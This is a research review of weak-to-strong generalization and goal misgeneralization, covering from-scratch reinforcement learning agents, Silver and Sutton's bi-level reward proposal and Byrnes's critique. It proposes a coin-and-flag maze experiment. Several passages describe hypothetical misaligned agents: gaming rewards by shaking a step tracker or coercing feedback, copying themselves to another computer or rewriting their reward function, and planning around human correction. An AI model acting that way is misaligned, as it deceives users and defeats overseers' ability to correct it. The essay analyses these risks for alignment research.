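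Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a model with several features, in which the true reward is a sum of tasks that each depend on one direction in the input. They assume that pretraining has already narrowed down each direction to a subspace whose dimension s is much smaller than the input dimension d, and has assigned a group of neurons to each task. A weak model that specializes in one task then labels inputs that the strong model generates. Awano and Suzuki prove that the strong model can find the task's direction with a number of examples that grows roughly as s^(3/2), regardless of d.

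This saves a great deal of data. Suppose d is 10,000, s is 100, and the task's first useful clue is of the fourth order. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the strong model needs about 1,000 examples, while the weak model trained on true labels would need about 10 billion, even with the same knowledge of the subspace. The strong model can also keep the features it uses for other tasks, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on inputs from all directions can make it lose those that resemble the target.

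The result makes precise the idea that weak labels elicit a concept instead of teaching it. But it assumes that pretraining has made the right concept easy to find, so it cannot be evidence that pretraining does this. The weak model's errors also limit the guaranteed accuracy. The result shows that the strong model can learn the task efficiently and keep its other abilities, but not that it will outperform its teacher on that task.

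### Students that succeed without pretraining

Other theoretical work shows that a student can outperform its teacher with no pretraining. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), both networks have two layers, and training changes only the second. The first layer is random, so the student has no learned representations, and its only advantage is its larger size.

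Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, explain how this works for an extremely wide student. They break the teacher's answers down into patterns e₁, e₂ and so on, with strengths a₁, a₂ and so on. After training for a time t, the student's output is

Σᵢ (1 − e^(−ψᵢt)) aᵢeᵢ(x)

where ψᵢ is the speed at which the student learns pattern i. Suppose that the true answer is a pattern with speed 1, and the teacher's errors are in patterns with speed 0.01. At time 5, the student has learned 99.3% of the teacher's version of the true pattern and only 4.9% of the errors. At time 500, it has learned 99.3% of the errors as well. The student outperforms its teacher only if training stops in between.

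The same mathematics explains why gradient descent favours the more salient of two features. The student succeeds because it learns the true pattern faster than the teacher's errors. If it learned the errors faster, stopping early would leave it with the errors and not the true pattern. These networks are a counterexample to the claim that weak-to-strong generalization requires pretraining, but they support the broader idea that a learner's own biases determine which part of a flawed signal it learns. When the starting weights are random, those biases come from the architecture and the data, and they may not favour what the supervisor intended.

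The student's possible gain over its teacher is also limited. If error is scaled so that a model that has learned nothing has an error of 1, the student's error is at best about the square of the teacher's. An error of 0.1 could fall to 0.01, but an error of 0.9 could fall only to 0.81. Medvedev and colleagues write that a strong student cannot "boost" a teacher that is barely better than chance. Oliveira and Paquette show that stopping training at a suitable time can bring the student's error down to this limit for certain simple targets, if a Gaussian approximation to the network is accurate.

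A CoinRun agent has to learn new features, which a random-feature network cannot do. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a student that learns its own features. Each input contains easy signals, hard signals or both, plus noise. The teacher is a linear network that can use the easy signals but is right only half the time on inputs with hard signals alone. The student is a nonlinear network with random starting weights, of a kind that can in principle classify every input correctly.

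Oh and colleagues prove that the student can reach almost zero error on new inputs even though it learns from the teacher's labels. The proof requires enough training examples that contain both the easy and the hard signal, so that the teacher can use the easy signal to give a useful label and the student can connect that label to the hard signal. With plentiful data, the improvement comes early in training. In their experiments, training until the student fitted all the teacher's labels brought its error back close to the teacher's.

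Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, identify conditions in which a student succeeds even though its teacher's labels are close to random guesses, and others in which the student also ends up guessing. Yao and colleagues point out that the inputs in Wu and Sahai's model are meant to represent pretrained features, so the result is not a clear case of success without pretraining.

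They consider the clearer cases consistent with their view that architecture and regularization can produce weak-to-strong generalization in particular mathematical settings, but pretraining is what makes it reliable in large language models. That is reasonable as a claim about language models, but it is weaker than their statement that pretraining is "fundamentally necessary". Given the counterexamples, the absence of pretraining does not by itself determine what a from-scratch agent will learn. That also depends on whether the intended goal is easier or harder for the agent to learn than the supervisor's mistakes.

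### Pretrained students that learn the wrong preferences

Pretraining does not guarantee that weak-to-strong training will succeed. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) treats a pretrained language model as a mixture of latent concepts, one of which the supervisor is trying to select. It proves that training on weak labels gives a biased estimate of the intended concept, even if the strong model is first used to improve the labels. A different procedure would find the intended concept given enough data, but it is not yet practical for language models.

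Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested whether pretrained students learn preferences that carry over to new data. They trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on labels from smaller ones, using a single dataset of human preferences about helpfulness or harmlessness. They then tested these students on other datasets about the same quality, with different questions, answer styles and methods of collecting preferences. Success on the original dataset did not reliably carry over. One student did better than its supervisor on the original dataset but slightly worse on one of the new ones.

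Le and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning had moved the network away from broadly useful pretrained features and towards features specific to one dataset. To limit this, their method, ANCHOR, penalizes changes in the network's final-layer activations. The table shows how many percentage points the student gained over its supervisor when both had trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset.

| Training method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
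|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weak-to-strong | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| ANCHOR | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

Across all experiments, ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. This supports the idea that pretrained representations contain something closer to the intended concept than the features that weak labels favour. However, one combination of model and datasets still did worse than its supervisor at every penalty strength and layer tested.

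Le and colleagues also separated the effect of wrong labels from the effect of changing datasets. On the new datasets, ordinary students averaged 6.37 points below the ceiling. Weak supervision accounted for only 1.15 of those points, and the rest of the gap remained when the training labels were correct. The training signal therefore seems to have been more ambiguous than wrong, since a single dataset can fit both "this answer is more helpful" and "this answer has the style that these raters liked". They caution that the datasets differ in several ways, so they cannot say which difference caused the problem.

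### From labels to rewards

Nearly all of this evidence comes from supervised learning, in which the student's answers do not affect which examples it sees next. Even the experiments with reward models usually end before any agent learns from the rewards. Burns and colleagues measured only how accurately their reward models predicted people's preferences. They say the effect of optimizing against such a model with reinforcement learning is an open question. Le and colleagues went slightly further by using their models to choose the best of four answers, but did not train a chatbot on the scores.

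Reinforcement learning could make the same mistakes more harmful. Even if a reward model is right about 99% of situations, an agent that learns from its scores may seek out the situations that the model overrates. A more capable agent can reach more of those situations.

Training from scratch could also rule out early stopping, the remedy that appears in most of the theory. A pretrained student can stop early because it only needs to select a concept, not learn the whole task. Yao's students went through their 4,000 examples once. A from-scratch agent has to learn both its skills and its goal from the same reward. Langosco's CoinRun agents needed about 200 million steps, and an agent that stopped early enough to avoid learning a supervisor's mistakes might not yet be able to play.

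The maze agent that Nait El Barj and Sautory trained with GPT-4's judgments is a partial exception, but it had already trained on the game's correct reward, so it did not have to learn to navigate from a fallible supervisor.

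## What the salience reading predicts for weakly supervised agents without human concepts

The salience argument ends with a prediction about agents that acquire difficult skills without human data. At least one well-funded company, Ineffable Intelligence in London, is trying to build such agents. Its founder, David Silver, led the research behind AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind. In April 2026 the company raised $1.1 billion, the largest seed investment ever in Europe according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. Two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describe the design as "No pre-training. No imitation." in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. The British government's investment fund, Sovereign AI (2026), has also invested and offers access to supercomputers. The company had no product in June, when Stanciuc (2026)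 reported its deal for computing power in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, so outsiders can only predict what its agents will pursue.

Silver has said little in public about how the company will give its agents the right goals. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026), he says it will train agents in simulations, where researchers can see how an agent treats others, including less intelligent ones. When Kahn reported on the company's new hires in September, the company confirmed them and declined to comment further.

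Watching an agent in simulations can fail to reveal its goal. In CoinRun, the agent's wrong goal became visible only when researchers moved the coin. Similarly, an agent that treats weaker characters well in every simulation might be responding to something else that always appeared with them.

### Feedback that adjusts the reward

Silver's most detailed proposal for steering such agents predates the company. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that agents need rewards based on the consequences of their actions. If an expert judges an action before anyone knows its results, they write, the agent cannot discover strategies that the expert underrates. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from measurements such as exam results, heart rate or carbon dioxide levels.

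No single measurement captures everything a user might want, so a neural network would combine them. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might calculate a reward from heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's satisfaction would then help to train this network. Silver and Sutton call the arrangement bi-level optimization. If φ stands for the reward network's weights, the two levels are:

- Lower level: find the policy π(φ) with the highest expected return under the reward r_φ.
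- Upper level: find the φ for which users give π(φ) the best feedback.

The feedback may fit several reward functions, so the reward network may learn a proxy. Even if it learns the right reward, the agent may learn a goal that merely coincides with that reward in training. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human data can guide a large amount of autonomous learning. On the salience reading, this works only if both the reward network and the agent can easily pick up the intended concept.

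The reward network could have human concepts even if the agent has none. Silver and Sutton do not say how the network would learn to interpret a request like "improve my fitness", and they do not rule out pretraining. They describe agents that learn mostly from experience, and one of their examples, the mathematics system AlphaProof, started with about 100,000 human proofs before generating a hundred million more. The investors' description of Ineffable's agent is stricter.

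Silver and Sutton expect this kind of agent to have some safety benefits. It could notice that people are unhappy and change its behaviour, and users could correct a bad reward gradually. They acknowledge that alignment might still be imperfect, that people would have fewer chances to intervene, and that moving away from human data may make systems harder to interpret. They also suggest that the time needed for physical experiments limits how fast an AI can improve itself. That limit would be weaker for an agent that learns mostly in simulations.

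Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will come from reinforcement learning but expects their plan to fail. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) argues that an agent could score well on any of the rewards they suggest by doing something dangerous. It could raise a step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or get good feedback by forcing the user to give it. If all the available rewards have such flaws, choosing among them flexibly does not help. Byrnes supports this with examples rather than a proof, so a safe combination may exist, but Silver and Sutton don't provide one. Silver said on a DeepMind podcast that he did not claim to have the answers.

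A second argument in the reply concerns goal misgeneralization. An actor-critic agent uses its critic to judge a plan before carrying it out. The critic's estimates should be accurate in familiar situations, but an inventive plan leads to unfamiliar ones. The reward can correct the critic afterwards, but that is too late if the agent's plan was to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its reward function. The CoinRun critic made the same kind of error, with much lower stakes, when it gave high estimates at the end wall.

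Byrnes also argues that learning what people want does not make an agent want it for them. In his example, an observer watching Ahmed queue for ice cream can learn that Ahmed wants ice cream, and that queuing is a way to get some, without coming to care whether he gets any. A network could therefore represent human wishes accurately and constantly use them to predict people while pursuing a different goal. This is another reason not to treat a successful probe as a measure of salience.

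His account of language models gives a rival explanation for why pretraining helps. A model trained to predict human text also produces human-like text, so it inherits some human behaviour directly. On the salience reading, pretraining helps by making human concepts easy for a later reward to pick out. Both could be true, but only the salience reading has implications for an agent that learns to act entirely from reward.

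In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), a later post, Byrnes is also pessimistic about using AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems. He notes that programmers write reward functions in code, not in natural language. That distinction is less sharp if the code calls a language model, as it did when GPT-4 judged routes through the maze, but the agent does not acquire human concepts just because its supervisor has them.

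### Three cases

The prediction depends on whether, when weak supervision begins, the intended concept is absent from the agent's network, present but less salient than a proxy, or present and more salient. The effect of further labels also depends on where the supervisor makes mistakes. The Bayesian example from the weak-to-strong experiments can show how.

Let S be the learner's starting odds in favour of the intended goal over the proxy, as a stand-in for their relative salience. Suppose that the two goals call for different behaviour in a share δ of the labelled situations, and that the supervisor's label favours the intended goal in a share q of those. In n labels, the intended goal gets nδq matches there and the proxy gets nδ(1 − q). Everywhere else they fit equally well. If each hypothesis again expects 90% of labels to agree with it, every extra match multiplies the odds by 9, so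 the odds become

S × 9^(nδ(2q − 1))

The supervisor's overall accuracy does not appear in this formula. Suppose that δ is 10% and the supervisor is always right in the other 90% of situations. A supervisor with a q of 75% is then right 97.5% of the time overall, and one with a q of 25% is right 92.5% of the time. Both are accurate overall, but more labels from the first move the learner towards the intended goal, while more labels from the second move it towards the proxy. The table shows which goal the learner favours if its starting odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of either goal.

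| Intended concept at the start | No distinguishing situations | Labels right in 75% of them | Labels right in 25% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Proxy | Proxy until the network learns the concept | Proxy |
| Present, less salient | Proxy | Proxy for about 63 labels, then intended goal | Proxy |
| Present, more salient | Intended goal | Intended goal | Intended goal for about 63 labels, then proxy |

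The numbers are only illustrative, because a network does not update odds this way and a reinforcement learning agent may need millions of steps, but the pattern can still be tested.

When the concept is absent, the agent should become skilful at pursuing something else that fits the rewards. If the supervisor is mostly wrong in situations where the two goals call for different behavior, more labels should make the agent match the supervisor's labels more closely, including the mistakes. If the supervisor is mostly right in those situations, the agent should eventually learn the concept, as CoinRun agents did when researchers displaced a few coins. Researchers can recognize in advance that the concept is absent if probes fail to find it and a copy of the network takes about as long to learn it from correct rewards as a network with random weights does.

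An agent that has the concept but finds a proxy more salient should start out with the same wrong goal as an agent that lacks the concept. But a small batch of correct labels from situations where the proxy and the intended goal differ should redirect it much sooner, because the other agent still has to learn the concept. More labels from situations where the two goals coincide should make no difference.

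If the intended concept is the more salient one, the agent should outperform its supervisor after relatively little feedback. If the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern the agent can learn, further labels should then make the agent worse, so its performance would peak partway through training. Random mistakes should not cause this decline, because they leave q above one half.

In reinforcement learning, δ is not fixed, and it may shrink if a successful proxy keeps the agent away from places where the two goals differ. The best argument for Silver and Sutton's proposal is that it could have the opposite effect. When the agent's behaviour upsets people, they complain, and their complaints supply labels in the situations where the proxy fails. This works only if people recognize the harm more often than not and can still change the agent. Byrnes expects this kind of correction to work well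 for years, then fail once agents can foresee it and plan around it.

### Would a rich world supply the concepts?

Human concepts might turn up without human data. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed what he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most details of a physical system have no effect on things far away from it. To predict how a tank of gas will affect its surroundings, for example, it is enough to know a few quantities such as temperature and pressure, and the position of each molecule hardly matters. If X is the full state of a system, Y is something distant and f(X) is the summary, then

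P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

Wentworth hypothesizes that the world contains many such summaries, that a wide range of learners will discover roughly the same ones, and that most everyday human concepts are among them. If so, an agent that learned in a sufficiently rich world would have many human concepts even without human data. AlphaZero's human-like chess concepts fit this hypothesis, although it also had concepts that grandmasters did not recognize.

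If the hypothesis is true, the first of the three cases should be rare for concepts like trees, tools and containers. It is less clear whether the hypothesis covers what people want. Summaries are useful only for predicting things the agent encounters, and in a simulation without people, a summary of human wishes wouldn't help it predict anything. An agent could master physics and engineering there without forming a concept of a person who would rather be left alone.

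Silver's plans provide a partial answer, because he told WIRED that simulated agents would learn to collaborate. Collaborating is easier when an agent can predict what its partners want, so these agents might form a general concept of another agent's goal and later apply it to people. This is plausible, but human wishes also involve things that simulated partners may lack, such as embarrassment or a dislike of being managed.

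An agent that has the right concept will also have similar ones. "What the user wants", "what the user will put up with" and "what makes the user give good feedback" are all useful for predicting people, and if an agent's reward depends on feedback, the last predicts reward best. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about which concepts a learner forms, while Byrnes's point about Ahmed applies to which of them it pursues. So a rich world could easily lead an agent to form the right concept without leading it to pursue that concept. That would still be very useful, since the agent could then need far fewer correct labels.

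Silver and Sutton think an experienced agent would discover forms of reasoning more efficient than human language. Its concepts could still match human ones, even if it combined them in unfamiliar ways. If its concepts did not match, people would find it harder to check which goal the agent had learned.

### Would the agent copy its supervisor's mistakes?

An agent trained without human data may avoid the imitation saliency that worried Burns and colleagues, because it starts with no model of human error. Silver made a related argument about beliefs to WIRED, saying that a language model released into a world where people believed the Earth was flat would go on believing it, while a system that could interact with the world could find out otherwise. Ravi Mhatre, one of Ineffable's investors, thinks the company's approach may produce better-aligned AI because it depends less on human behaviour.

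The argument is stronger for beliefs than for goals. An agent that believes the Earth is flat will make predictions that fail, so its experience contains evidence against the belief. But if a supervisor rewards the wrong thing, an agent that pursues it succeeds by the only measure it has. Nothing in its experience shows that the reward is mistaken unless the agent already has some reason to pursue what the supervisor meant.

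An agent can also reproduce errors without modeling the person who made them, as Burns's students did when the longest questions had the wrong labels. Similarly, a supervisor who tends to reward work that looks finished could teach an agent to make its work look finished. The agent would need to detect whether work looks finished, which may be easier to learn than detecting whether it is correct.

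An agent that spends years seeking human feedback also has a strong incentive to learn how people give it. Silver and Sutton want it to recognize concern and distress, which would require a fairly good model of its users. Ignorance of people should therefore offer the most protection early in training and less as the agent gains experience. One testable prediction is that a from-scratch agent should at first copy complicated human mistakes less often than a pretrained one, but the difference should shrink as feedback accumulates. If the difference persisted, Mhatre's optimism would have some support, and one part of the pessimistic prediction would be wrong.

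### From one coin to a whole world

The game experiments are a narrow basis for predictions about very capable agents. The networks were small, and in the main examples researchers deliberately kept one correlation intact. Moving the coin in a few training levels was enough to prevent the failure in CoinRun, and a world with weather, accidents and other agents would break many such correlations without anyone planning it.

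This is a good reason to expect fewer crude failures. But variety breaks a correlation only if it separates the correlated features, and CoinRun's varied training levels all kept the coin at the end. The correlations most likely to survive in a rich world are those that the training setup maintains, such as the one between an outcome and the instrument that measures it. In a simulated fitness task, the step tracker might stay on the user's wrist in every episode because nobody programmed a way to remove it. An agent trained there would have no experience that separated walking from a rising count, and more exercise routines, bodies and landscapes would not change that.

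Larger networks could make proxy goals more or less likely. Hermann's team found a stronger bias towards easily extracted features in deeper networks, whereas the larger students in Burns's experiments copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. This contrast fits the salience argument, since Hermann's networks started from random weights and Burns's were pretrained, but the networks also differed in almost every other respect. A larger agent may detect the intended concept more easily, but it may also detect many proxies that a smaller one would miss, such as the measuring instrument and the supervisor's habits. The game results therefore make proxy goals a realistic possibility for such agents, but we can't use them to estimate how often these goals will occur.

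### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have measured how salient the competing goals were and then trained the same reinforcement learning agent on the same erroneous reward, both with and without pretraining. Yao's language models only compared answers, Gerigk's robot policies all started from a pretrained network, and Brown and Young's agents learned from a correct reward.

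A small version of the experiment would be feasible. Suppose each maze contains a coin and a flag in random places, so position cannot serve as a proxy. In 90% of mazes they are side by side and the agent touches both. In the other 10% they are apart, the first one the agent touches ends the episode, and the supervisor, who is supposed to reward the coin, rewards the flag three times out of four. These mistakes give flag-seeking a slight advantage, since an agent that always seeks the flag earns the reward in 97.5% of mazes and one that always seeks the coin earns it in 92.5%.

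Four groups of agents would have the same architecture and differ only in how the image-processing part of the network started:

- random weights,
- pretraining on labelled pictures that include coins but no flags,
- pretraining on labelled pictures that include flags but no coins,
- pretraining on unlabelled images from the game.

The second and third groups matter most. They have equal amounts of pretraining, so general improvements in vision should help both about equally, but the salience reading predicts that they will learn opposite goals. None of this pretraining teaches the agent how to act, so a difference in their goals could not come from imitating human behaviour, which Byrnes uses to explain the friendliness of language models.

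Before the main training, the researchers would make three copies of each network. They would train one to fetch coins and another to fetch flags, each with a correct reward and only that object in the maze, and record how long each took to learn. The ratio of the two times measures the relative salience of the coin and the flag for that network, without using the outcome that salience is supposed to explain. They would train the third copy on the full task with correct rewards, to confirm that the agent can pursue the coin when it is apart from the flag.

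Random seeds changed the preferences of maze agents in earlier experiments, so a handful of runs per group would not be enough. If 50% of agents in one group and 70% in another sought the coin, detecting the difference with 80% probability at the usual 5% threshold would take about 90 runs per group. Ramanauskas and Şimşek needed 40 minutes to train each of their simplified maze agents. At that rate, each group would take about 60 hours on one graphics processor, not counting the extra copies. The researchers would also have to save every agent at many points in training, because the salience reading predicts that some agents will pursue the coin early and switch to the flag later.

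The reading would be most damaged if the measured ratio did not predict which object an agent pursues, either between groups or between seeds within a group. If agents pretrained on coins and agents pretrained on flags ended up with the same mixture of goals at every stage, making a concept easier to learn would not have affected which goal the reward selected. If the ratio predicted goals well but pretraining hardly changed it, the failure would be more limited, because salience would still matter and only the assumption that human data makes the difference would be wrong. A from-scratch agent that learned to seek the coin would not contradict the reading, provided that the coin was already the more salient object for that network.

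Experiments with coins and flags cannot show whether an agent would learn to care about what people want. To test this, the researchers could add a scripted character that wants one of several objects, reveals which one by how it moves, and turns on a lamp when it gets it. The supervisor would see only the lamp. In the test mazes, the agent could turn on the lamp itself. Some agents would first train in worlds where they benefit from predicting other characters, and others in worlds with no other characters. If the first group then fetched the object and the second turned on the lamp, the result would give real support to Silver's hope for collaborative simulations. If a probe could read the character's wish from the first group's networks but those agents turned on the lamp anyway, the natural abstraction hypothesis could be right even though the agents had the wrong goal.
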